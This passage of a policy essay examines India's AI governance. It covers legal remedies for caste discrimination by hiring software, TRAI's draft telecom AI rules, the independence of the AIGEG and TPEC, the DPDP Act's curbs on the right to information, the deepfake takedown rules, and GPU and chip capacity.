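When a company uses software to rank applicants, nothing in the guidelines obliges it to tell a rejected applicant that it did so. Once its main provisions apply, the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act may entitle her to a summary of the data the company holds on her and what it does with them, but not to an explanation of her score. Even if she learns about the software, a single rejection doesn't prove discrimination. She would need to see how the same application fares under a different surname, and only the company or its supplier can easily run that comparison. An audit would routinely include this test, but no one is required to commission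 an audit.

Then she needs a law that applies. For discrimination by recruitment tools, the committee lists four:

- The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016, which concerns disability.
- The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019, which concerns gender identity.
- The Code on Wages, 2019, which bars discrimination by gender in pay and recruitment.
- The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989.

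Only the last deals with caste. ("Scheduled Castes" is the legal category that covers most Dalits.) Under the Act, it is a crime for someone outside these communities to prevent a member from taking a job open to others. That could in principle cover a biased shortlist, but Parliament wrote the Act with human offenders in mind. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody at the company obstructed her. A recruiter who never looked at her surname and trusted the ranking has a fairly good defence.

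The Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955, which is not on the committee's list, may fit better. It punishes anyone who keeps a person out of a job "on the ground of untouchability". When the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the court presumes that this was the ground unless the accused proves otherwise. The Act also has a provision on offences by companies. The maximum penalty for a first offence is six months in prison and a fine of 500 rupees. Whether a court would apply either statute to a software ranking is an open question.

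The other laws in the committee's annexes do not help the applicant much. Consumer law does not apply because she is not the employer's customer. The DPDP Act regulates whether the company may use her data, but she gave the company her surname herself, and it was correct.

It is also unclear who is responsible. The employer is the obvious party to blame because it made the decision, but it could blame the vendor of the ranking tool, and the vendor could blame the developer of the model. Their contracts may settle who pays whom, but the applicant is not a party to them. Graded liability could eventually divide responsibility among the three if the government put it into law.

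She could use the company's grievance channel, if it has one, or go to the police. If the police register a case under the 1989 Act, she may qualify for a relief payment from the state. She could also complain to the National Commission for Scheduled Castes, which can summon witnesses and documents but can only recommend action. No statute gives her a clear right to compensation from a private employer for caste discrimination in hiring, or to have her application reviewed again. Haksar asks how AI governance will deal with cases like this, and at present it mostly will not when the employer is a private one in India.

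### Malhotra's conditions for self-regulation

Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, calls the guidelines a bet on self-regulation. She argues that voluntary commitments "may stand a chance" only under five conditions: a competitive market, innovation directed at social goals, a full assessment of risks, transparency backed by independent audits, and redress for people who suffer harm.

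Malhotra's point about competition is central to judging the committee's approach, because concern for reputation restrains a company only if its customers can leave. She cites a study by the Competition Commission of India that found that a few large firms dominate several levels of the country's AI market. Where that is true, a bad transparency report may do a company little harm. In the hiring case, the pressure is even weaker because the employer chooses the software but the applicant bears the harm.

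She would also make incident reporting mandatory and public. This would stop firms from staying silent, but would lose some of the candour the committee hoped to get from confidentiality. One compromise would be to require firms to report serious incidents to a regulator, with a summary made public. On audits, she worries that responsible firms will bear the costs while others avoid scrutiny, and that dominant companies will shape the standards in their own favour.

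Malhotra's historical evidence is more mixed. She cites corruption at the Medical Council of India, which used to regulate doctors, the accounting fraud at the software company Satyam, and the bank fraud involving the jeweller Nirav Modi. All three show insiders failing to police one another, but the medical council was a statutory body, and binding laws already covered company accounts and banks. The scandals are therefore at least as much evidence against the committee's faith in existing law as against voluntary codes. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are a closer parallel. According to a review in MIT Technology Review that Malhotra cites, they led to more safety testing and watermarking but did little to protect consumers or stop the use of personal data without consent.

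Malhotra says the guidelines leave complaint mechanisms entirely to the companies that deploy AI. This accurately describes the companies' position but is slightly unfair to the committee, which also recommended that the government "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms". Her main objection still stands, because the committee did not say which law should contain the mandate, what a complainant could win, or who would hear an appeal.

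### The defence: existing law and sector regulators

Critics usually understate the case for the committee's approach. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, so India does not need a second law against it. Banking and telecom regulators understand credit models and networks better than a new AI authority would. The committee also argued that voluntary measures can supply evidence for binding rules later, which is a reasonable way to avoid regulating a fast-moving technology badly.

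For this to work, sector regulators have to turn the principles into duties. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) took a step towards this on 30 October 2026, when it released draft guidelines on AI. Their purpose is "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in telecoms, according to an official statement carried in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

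TRAI's draft rules for telecom operators go well beyond voluntary codes. According to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), each operator would need a board-approved AI policy that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. A designated officer would have to approve every system before use, after assessments of its validity and likely impact. A committee under a senior executive would oversee the company's AI. The operator would record and investigate every AI incident, report the serious ones to TRAI, and keep a separate database of harm to customers and how it resolved each case.

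TRAI also wants to make telecom operators directly answerable for failures of the AI they use, including systems from outside vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Unlike the job applicant, a customer would not have to work out whether the fault lay with the operator, its supplier or the supplier's model.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the draft would also require companies to check before deployment that a system produces fair results, and employees to step in when it makes a wrong decision. In a September speech, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had warned that automated fraud-detection systems could wrongly flag legitimate customers, and said that consumers' trust depends partly on "effective redressal when something goes wrong" (*TRAI chief urges safeguards and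 oversight for telecom AI*, The Pioneer, 2026).

The draft is evidence for the defence, but it has gaps. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that TRAI has not defined what makes an incident critical, high, moderate or low in severity, nor set deadlines for reporting. Until TRAI defines these levels and sets deadlines, an operator cannot know when it has broken a reporting rule. The company's own officer and committee would also do most of the checking. Operators would have to handle complaints, but neither Free Press Journal nor EconoTimes mentions a specific fine for breaking the rules or compensation for customers.

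The draft is not in force either. TRAI took comments until 27 November and set no date for a final decision. This first draft for telecoms came nearly a year after the national guidelines. Telecoms has an experienced regulator and a few large companies, so other sectors may well take longer.

The draft's scope, AI in telecom networks and services, exposes a deeper weakness in the defence. The rules would apply if an operator's fraud filter wrongly blocked a Dalit customer, but apparently not if its hiring software rejected a Dalit applicant, because recruitment is neither a network nor a telecom service. Hiring takes place in every sector and has no regulator of its own. The committee's lists of institutions for AI governance, which it called illustrative, name ministries from agriculture to external affairs but omit the labour ministry.

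TRAI itself once thought sector-by-sector regulation was too narrow. In July 2023 it told the government that it was important to examine AI's impact "across all sectors rather than focusing only on telecom" (TRAI, 2023). It recommended a common framework and the immediate creation of an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, an independent statutory body to regulate uses of AI, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Releases Recommendations on AI and Big Data in Telecom Sector*. Two years later, Ravindran's committee acknowledged "the absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies" and proposed to make up for it with a coordinating group, which can ask the labour ministry to act on hiring software but cannot hear a job applicant's complaint.

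The other half of the defence, that existing law already settles who is liable, was tested the same day. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a body set up by the software industry association Nasscom, published a guide to liability for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that incidents involving such systems had already revived the debate over binding oversight. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026), the guide explains how "established binding doctrines" apply when AI from several vendors acts on its own. It proposes no new standards.

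This supports the committee up to a point. If DSCI is right, courts can hold someone responsible for what an AI agent does without a new statute. But the committee had listed "clear liability regimes" and an official circular on the applicable laws among its short-term actions. If the law were already clear to companies, they would have little need for an industry body to explain it a year later. Courts also do not have to follow the guide, which Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a discussion paper still open to industry feedback.

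The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) wrote its AI liability guide for businesses that buy and deploy AI. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) describes the guide as dividing liability among those businesses, AI developers and service providers. This should help a company negotiate a contract with its supplier, and may make companies more careful about what they buy. The guide does not give people outside the contract any new right to claim against the companies.

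## Accountability of the government itself

The Indian state answers to Parliament, the courts and the Constitution for its use of AI, so critics go too far when they call it unchecked. But the guidelines add no new check. The two bodies the government has set up under them consist of ministers, officials, academics and industry representatives, and neither has to publish anything. Two of the laws the guidelines rely on have also increased the government's control over information.

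Part 4 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* advises only industry and regulators, although a police force that buys a facial recognition system uses AI just as a bank does. An annex on foreign policies summarises New Zealand's Algorithm Charter of 2020, which sets out six commitments for government agencies on using algorithms fairly and transparently, but Ravindran's committee did not propose an Indian version. The committee's seven sutras cover every sector, so a government department could choose to follow them, but it faces no consequences if it does not.

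### Who sits on the two bodies

In February, Haksar asked in National Herald what the AI Governance Group would do and how it would answer to the people and Parliament. The group did not exist until 13 April 2026, when MeitY created it by office memorandum, a routine form of government order. MeitY set up the expert committee, TPEC, on the same day.

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members, all ministers or officials. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs the group, and Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, is vice-chair. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members. Both line-ups differ from what Ravindran's committee suggested.

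| | Suggested in November 2025 | Ordered in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the group | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities and others | None |
| Other members of the group | NITI Aayog and the scientific adviser's office | The head of NITI Aayog, the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser and the National Security Council Secretariat |
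| Expert committee | Specialists in research, engineering, law and policy, public administration and national security | The MeitY secretary, two professors and three industry bodies |

Ravindran's committee had called its list for the group illustrative, so MeitY was free to change it. The new chair, Vaishnaw, is not obviously a worse choice than the scientific adviser. The adviser would have been more independent of MeitY, but members of Parliament can question a minister but not an adviser. However, Vaishnaw also runs the ministries of railways and of information and broadcasting, so he would be judging his own departments if the group ever examined cameras at railway stations or the government's treatment of online news.

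The absence of regulators from the group caused some public discussion in April, according to IAPP. Leaving them out looks odd because the group is supposed to coordinate their work, and the Data Protection Board or the Reserve Bank could have told ministers where their plans conflicted with existing law. But a regulator may find it easier to disagree with a policy if it did not sit on the minister-chaired group that made it.

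Outsiders have a voice through TPEC, where industry holds half of the seats. Its three seats go to Nasscom, DSCI and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology, which represents hardware makers. Nasscom set up DSCI, so two of the three seats trace back to Nasscom. The order names the organisations but not their representatives. The professors are Ravindran himself and Rajat Moona, the director of the engineering institute IIT Gandhinagar. Both are computer scientists, and the order reserves no seat for a lawyer.

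Civil society, consumer groups, trade unions and organisations that represent Dalits or religious minorities have no seat on either body. In 2025, Mohandas and her colleagues asked for safeguards against industry capture of a similar body, and the order contains none of them.

Industry has knowledge that officials need, and Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* points out that TPEC only advises, while the AIGEG and the ministries make the decisions. These are fair reasons to give companies seats on TPEC, but they don't explain why the people on whom companies and the state use AI have none.

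### What the group can do

The order gives the AIGEG nine tasks. Six come almost word for word from the guidelines, including coordinating policy across ministries and studying gaps in the law. The other three concern jobs and the pace of adoption. The official statement reported in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* linked the group to both the guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review. The survey had called for an authority to align the use of AI with labour market conditions.

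One of the group's new tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". If the group applied this to government projects, it could restrain the state's own use of AI, though perhaps only weakly. The order lists four considerations: data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity of workers to adjust. A police facial recognition system might pass easily. The police already hold photographs, a vendor can supply the skills, the system eliminates few jobs, and no statute bans it outright. Risks to people's rights count only if the group treats them as part of "legal frameworks". The order also does not specify what a ministry must do when the group marks its project "defer".

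Neither order mentions rights, privacy or discrimination, which answers Haksar's question about human rights. The word "accountable" appears in only one task, which is to make sure "that firms are held accountable for compliance with local laws". In late April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on the group's early plans, and the proposed law was likewise for companies, including developers of language models and chatbots.

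The group has a mandate to oversee AI governance initiatives "across the public and private sector", and a determined chair could use it to ask a ministry difficult questions. But the order gives the group no power to demand documents, stop a project or hear citizens' complaints.

A retired senior civil servant made a related objection in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). The writer thinks the group can't compel a reluctant ministry to act, and complains that defence, education, industry and academia have no permanent place on it. The article concludes that "coordination without coercive authority produces reports, not results," though the order does not require reports either. The writer proposes a Supreme AI Council under the prime minister. Ministries would probably obey such a council, but it would not make the government any more answerable to outsiders,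 because the prime minister already leads the government whose projects the council would review.

### Are the bodies independent?

A body is independent of a ministry to the extent that someone else controls who joins and leaves it, the ministry cannot withhold its money, and it can act against the ministry's wishes, for instance by publishing a critical finding or blocking a project without permission.

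The AIGEG fails all three. MeitY created it by order, with the approval of the IT minister, who chairs it, and a later order could change its members or abolish it. The original order mentions no budget or staff. Its members are ministers and their officials, who are unlikely to refuse the government anything.

TPEC is no better able to hold the government to account, despite its outside members. Its chair, the MeitY secretary, is also the convener of the AIGEG and works for the minister who chairs the AIGEG. The order gives Ravindran and Moona no way to put any disagreement with the ministry on record. The government says, in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), that the committee supplies expert inputs for "well-informed decisions".

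The criticism that the AIGEG is not independent of the government has force because no other body in the framework provides independent oversight. Faulting the AIGEG itself is a little unfair, since coordinating groups of ministers are not independent in any country, or expected to be. The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to a government programme, and sector regulators, though more distant from ministers, mostly supervise companies. A person wronged by a state agency's use of AI is left with the remedies that existed before the guidelines, chiefly the courts.

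### Answering to Parliament and the public

Neither order requires minutes, an annual report or publication of TPEC's advice, and neither mentions Parliament. Parliament can still scrutinise the group by questioning Vaishnaw on the floor of either house and calling his officials before committees.

The most useful of these is the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examined AI in its twenty-seventh report, *Impact of emergence of Artificial Technology and related issues*. The committee chose the subject itself, heard evidence from MeitY and reported to Parliament. Ministers cannot be members. The government normally has to respond to the committee's recommendations but does not have to follow them. MeitY also has a consultative committee, where members of Parliament discuss policy with the ministry. This is a weaker check because the minister presides. Digital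 India, a government website, describes a meeting on AI and electronics that Vaishnaw chaired and at which his officials gave the presentations.

Haksar is right that the framework gives Parliament no means of holding the government accountable. Members can still use the ordinary means, but these work only when members know what to ask. For anyone outside Parliament, the main tool is a request under the Right to Information Act, which the government recently narrowed through the same data protection law that the guidelines cite as a safeguard.

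### The data protection law and the right to know

Critics say the DPDP Act weakens both the right to information and privacy. It keeps more personal information secret, which makes it harder for citizens to learn about officials, but it also gives officials wide exemptions when they collect information about citizens.

The first half of the complaint concerns one clause of the Right to Information Act, the exemption for personal information. Previously, an official could withhold such information if it had nothing to do with any public activity or interest, or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, the official had to consider whether a larger public interest justified disclosure. The clause also said that information that could not be denied to Parliament could not be denied to a citizen. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting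 the RTI* explains that the DPDP Act removed all of this. The exemption now reads, in full, "information which relates to personal information".

If a journalist asked MeitY who represents Nasscom on TPEC and whether that person owns shares in an AI company, the new wording would let the ministry refuse on the ground that the answer relates to a person. Under the old wording, the ministry would have had to explain why a government adviser's private interests had no bearing on public activity, or why disclosing them would be an unwarranted intrusion.

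Another provision of the Right to Information Act still allows a public authority to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm, and a conscientious official could use it in the journalist's case. The petitioners in the Supreme Court say this safeguard is not enough. Their strongest argument is that public interest used to be part of the test for withholding personal information, whereas now the exemption applies first and the authority has to be persuaded to lift it.

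The second half of the complaint is about the state's own use of data. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) sets out the disputed provisions:

- The Act relaxes its rules for anyone who processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence.
- It does not apply at all to agencies that the central government names on grounds such as national security or public order.
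- The government can require companies to hand over information, and can stop them from telling the person concerned if disclosure might affect national security.
- Selection committees appoint the Data Protection Board, and the petitioners say the executive dominates those committees.

The last point matters because the government is likely to be a party to some of the cases the board decides. On the tests used above, the board is more independent than the AIGEG because it has statutory powers, but it does poorly on appointments.

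The exemptions could apply to AI if, for example, a police force built a face database from security-camera footage. A company doing the same would generally need a lawful basis under the Act and would owe duties to the people in the footage. The police could claim an exemption by arguing that the database helps to detect crime. If the government also placed the force on its list of exempt agencies, the Act would no longer apply to the database, and people could not complain to the board about it.

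Some exemption is unavoidable because police cannot ask a suspect for consent, and European data protection law also treats policing and national security separately. The petitioners object to the absence of safeguards, such as an outside review of whether the surveillance is necessary. The Constitution provides some protection. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, so even an exempt agency has to show that an intrusion is lawful and proportionate, but only if someone discovers the intrusion and goes to court.

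The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate gave examples of the risk in their February report. According to Newslaundry, they were especially concerned about predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. If the police have made more arrests in a Muslim or Dalit neighbourhood, the software may send them back there, and the arrests they then make appear to confirm the forecast. The two groups also objected to opaque software in elections, including revisions of the electoral roll, where an error could prevent a citizen from voting.

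They asked for a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition for mass surveillance. They also made the more modest request that the state's purchase and use of AI be transparent and subject to independent oversight and risk assessment. A government that rejects the ban could still accept the oversight, which the April orders most clearly lack.

### The Supreme Court case

Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, filed the lead petition on 2 February 2026. The news organisation The Reporters' Collective, the journalist Nitin Sethi and the National Campaign for People's Right to Information brought two more. In a statement on the case, The Reporters' Collective (2026) accused the government of having "pitted our right to privacy against our right to information".

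On 16 February, as the summit opened, three judges led by Chief Justice Surya Kant referred the petitions to a larger bench. LiveLaw's *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas* quotes the court's mild wording in its headline, but such a referral usually means the judges see a serious constitutional question. The judges refused to suspend the disputed provisions in the meantime. Rediff's *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) quotes them as unwilling to "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case.

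The court had listed the case for March, but when it heard arguments on 7 August, the bench still had three judges and the government had not filed its formal reply. Prashant Bhushan, for the petitioners, argued that the court had already settled the balance between privacy and the right to information in an earlier judgment. He added that the amendment also covers paper records, although the DPDP Act is supposed to deal only with digital data. Another lawyer, Nisha Bhambhani, warned that reporters might need consent from the people they investigate, who could later demand that the material be erased.

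The judges said they would examine whether a law can ban the disclosure of personal information outright, but did not indicate how they would rule. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that the court said it would have to carefully balance the two rights.

In October the challenge spread beyond activists and small news sites. The Digital News Publishers Association filed its own petition on behalf of 21 publishers, including Network18 and NDTV, according to The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body’s petition* (2026). Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's richest businessmen, control those two companies, and neither is known as an opponent of the government. The publishers also asked the court to suspend the provisions they challenge. The court had refused to do so in February, but Hindustan Times' *Data protection law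 challenge* (2026) reports that on 27 October it asked the government to respond to the new request. It will next hear the case on 17 November, together with the older petitions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

The Federal cites the litigation as a reason to doubt the guidelines. That is reasonable, though a pending case does not show who is right. The amendment to the Right to Information Act has been in force since November 2025, but the government gave companies up to 18 months from then to meet their main privacy duties. The government can therefore use the new secrecy clause now, before citizens have most of the new protections.

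### The February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules

The other disputed law is the IT Rules, which govern online platforms. MeitY amended them days before the summit, and the changes took effect on 20 February, the summit's last day. The changes work in five steps.

1. **Synthetic content.** The rules cover audio, images and video that someone has made or altered by computer so that they look real and show a person or event convincingly. Text on its own does not count. Nor do routine editing, good-faith translation, and ordinary teaching or research material.
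2. **Labels.** Services that generate such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata, or hidden information about its origin. They may not let users strip these out. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer.
3. **Removal orders.** A court can order a platform to take down unlawful content. So can an authorised government official, without asking a judge first.
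4. **The deadline.** The platform has three hours to comply. The earlier limit was 36.
5. **The sanction.** A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post.

The Federal merges two procedures when it gives the earlier limit as 24 to 36 hours. The 24-hour limit applied when a person complained to a platform about content that showed them naked or in a sexual act, or that impersonated them. The amendment cut that limit to two hours. The new three-hour limit applies to orders from courts and officials. It isn't confined to deepfakes, so an official can use it against a genuine video or a typed post if the content is unlawful.

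IAPP reported in April that a new MeitY draft would go further by requiring labels on video to stay "continuous and clearly visible". The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news outlets, demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments, and SFLC.in warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship".

Older parts of the IT Rules have been challenged in court since 2021, with mixed results. The Federal reports that these challenges are before the Supreme Court, but that court sent a batch of them to the Delhi High Court in 2024. In the same year, the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit mark online statements about the government as false. Officials' power to order removals has so far survived. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by the social media company X to Sahyog,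 the online portal through which officials send removal orders.

### Objections to the three-hour rule

Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, criticised the new three-hour deadline on the sidelines of the summit. According to The Federal, he warned that the government could misuse it and that Meta would struggle to verify whether an objection was valid. Meta has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the practical problem is real. An order may arrive at night and concern a video in Assamese about a local land dispute. The company then has three hours to find someone who understands the video, check the legal ground and decide.

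The incentives make a careful decision less likely. A platform that removes a lawful video annoys the uploader but loses almost nothing, while one that keeps an unlawful video may become liable for it. A sensible company with three hours to decide will usually remove the video.

The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate expect platforms to start scanning for suspect material before any order arrives, and call the result "collateral censorship". Automatic filters might then block a news report because its author had used AI to translate it or make it clearer. The exemption for good-faith translation should protect such a report in law, but a filter cannot easily detect good faith. The two groups also note that the rules contain no explicit exemption for journalism, art or satire. A comedian who faked a minister's speech could therefore have to label it,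 and an official might treat a convincing fake as deception.

Their other objections concern anonymity. A whistleblower who uses an AI tool to black out names in a document might leave a permanent trace in the file. It is hard to say how often this would happen, since the rules exempt much routine editing and a redacted document is not normally a deepfake. The groups' stronger objection is that, even without a prior court order, a platform may have to tell the authorities who posted unlawful synthetic content, which would put a journalist's source at risk.

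### The government's case for speed

The government said it aimed to deal with deepfakes, misinformation and other unlawful synthetic content that invades privacy or threatens national security. Speaking about future regulation in October, Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Ravindran's committee said in November 2025 that women bear the brunt of deepfakes.

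The best argument for a short deadline is that most of the damage happens early. Under the old 36-hour limit, a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from an election could appear on the eve of the vote and lawfully stay up until the polls had closed. A fabricated clip of an attack on a temple or mosque could start a riot the same evening. The old limit is too long for such cases, and critics who want it back need to address them.

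Courts can also act quickly, but mainly for people who can afford a lawsuit. In April the Delhi High Court restrained the use of AI fakes of the film star Allu Arjun, and the Bombay High Court said it would order the removal of deepfakes of another actor, Kartik Aaryan. A student whose classmates have made a sexual deepfake of her is unlikely to hire a lawyer and reach a High Court the same day.

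Her case supports the two-hour limit on complaints better than the three-hour limit on official orders, because she can complain directly to the platform without an official having to decide what is unlawful. The three-hour rule is easiest to defend for fraud, incitement and election fakes, but it covers much more, and the government has not explained why an order against an ordinary critical post needs the same speed.

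A fast removal is also less dangerous when someone independent reviews it soon after. Under changes that took effect in November 2025, a removal order must come from a fairly senior official and state its legal basis, and an officer of at least secretary rank must review these orders every month. These limits are useful, but the reviewing officer works for the government that issued the order, and a post removed within three hours could stay down for weeks before the review. A user who wants an independent decision has to go to court.

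## Infrastructure, energy and institutional capacity

In October 2026 a senior Indian official said that the country was not using enough of the AI chips available under the government's programme, while Indian start-ups complained that they could not get chips. This makes the "infrastructure gap" hard to judge as a single claim. India's weaknesses are clearest in chipmaking and in the skills that hospitals, schools and officials need to check AI systems. The objection about electricity is weaker nationally than locally, and the claim that India needs its own leading AI model before it can govern AI is mostly wrong.

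### Computing power

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations for training and running AI models. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies buy most of the chips and bid to rent them out cheaply, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW* gives the average subsidised price as Rs 65 an hour, about a third of the global average. Powerful chips cost more. The blog veda.ng lists a 2025 bid price of Rs 153 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a common choice for training large models. A 40 per cent subsidy would reduce that to about Rs 92.

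The government's count of these GPUs has barely changed in a year. It was 38,231 in November 2025, and IANS (2026) reported the same number in March. At the summit, Vaishnaw had promised 20,000 more in the coming weeks (Digital India, *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*). In October the official figure was still "more than 38,000" (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). The government was then inviting bids for another 10,000 and expected the total to pass 50,000. Its stated target is 100,000, and Abhishek Singh of MeitY has said India may need as many as 200,000 (Priyadarshini, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*, 2026).

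The American company xAI reported having about 200,000 GPUs at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis by 2025, and companies have since built larger sites. India's entire subsidised pool has about a fifth as many GPUs, which 14 companies supply from several cities. Companies in India also own or rent chips outside the scheme, but the government presents the pool as its answer to the shortage.

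In March, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs on the government's portal. It attributed this to slow deployment and allocation, and to users' lack of money. The underlying figures, which veda.ng takes from the Economic Times, show that suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, with 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use.

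The government told parliament in August that it had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for only ten days. But the figure probably leaves out some of the biggest users, because the start-up Sarvam AI alone reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

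Some start-ups wait for chips because they want to own the hardware. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), the founder of a robotics company said that a GPU card can take three or four months to arrive while the whole team waits. Other start-ups need capacity they can count on for years, which the public pool has been bad at providing. A consultant interviewed for Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) said that a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to adapt a model on the government's chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the GPUs suit running models better than training the largest ones. He also recalled breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a state supercomputer for AI.

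In response to the idle chips, the government will use its latest round of bidding to buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as users apply. It is also likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This would keep the suppliers profitable until Indian demand grows, but Indian users may then find the chips committed to other customers.

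Spending has also lagged. The mission's outlay is Rs 10,372 crore over five years, a little over $1 billion (a crore is ten million). By 9 February 2026, almost two years after the cabinet approved it, the agency in charge had received Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9 per cent, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng. The scheme's design partly explains this, because a subsidy on use costs little when few people use it.

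Data may be a more lasting problem than chips. The government's February briefing reports more than 9,500 datasets on its data platform, AIKosh, while another government document, from the Press Information Bureau, gives 7,541 for the same month. Neither count is a good measure of quality. AIKosh is allocated about 2 per cent of the AI mission's outlay, while computing is allocated more than 40 per cent. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev 2026) argues that these priorities are backwards because computing gets cheaper without public help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. The argument about data is stronger than the one about computing, because although computing does get cheaper in the long run, that doesn't help a company that cannot get chips now.

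### Chips and dependence on foreign models

India designs many chips but makes few, and none of the kind used to train large AI models. According to the government's Digital India website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". By August 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs 1.64 lakh crore (1.64 trillion rupees), and three had begun commercial production. In July the cabinet approved a second programme with a budget of Rs 1.27 lakh crore (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026).

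These projects will not replace Nvidia soon. Most of them package and test chips. The largest planned factory, Tata's at Dholera in Gujarat, is designed for 28-nanometre and older technology, several generations behind current AI chips. The Economist, quoted by The Federal, similarly forecast that success would at most mean making "some lower-grade chips" and importing the better ones. Vaishnaw said in October that he could see a path to Indian-designed chips for inference (running finished models), which is an easier goal than chips for training.

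The Federal's larger worry is that a foreign power could use India's dependence against it in a conflict. A smaller version of this has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned it, although Nayara had broken no Indian law. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

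How much damage a cut-off would do depends on what India has lost:

- If an Indian hospital uses a model over the internet, the supplier can stop the service overnight.
- If the hospital has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy and run it, nobody can take the copy back.
- If a country stops selling chips to India, existing chips keep working, but Indian companies cannot easily replace or add to them.

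Inviting foreign companies to build data centres in India does not remove the first risk. Indian authorities could seize a data centre but might not be able to keep its services running. Indian models would help, and so would foreign open-weight models. The payments company Juspay already sees running open models on its own GPUs as an alternative to paying American laboratories per use. Neither kind of model protects India from a chip embargo, because both run on imported hardware.

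The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt. So far, these have produced two language models from Sarvam, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. Some of the new models beat leading foreign ones on regional tests, especially at understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. These results do not show that the models match the best ones at hard general tasks, but they could still serve as a fallback. If a foreign supplier left, a government office that uses AI to read Tamil forms could manage with a weaker model that reads Tamil well.

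India has also tried to lower the risk through diplomacy. On the sidelines of the summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for minerals and AI. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, says this undermines India's talk of data sovereignty. Joining may make an American cut-off less likely, but it may also leave India more exposed if relations with Washington worsen.

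### Electricity and water

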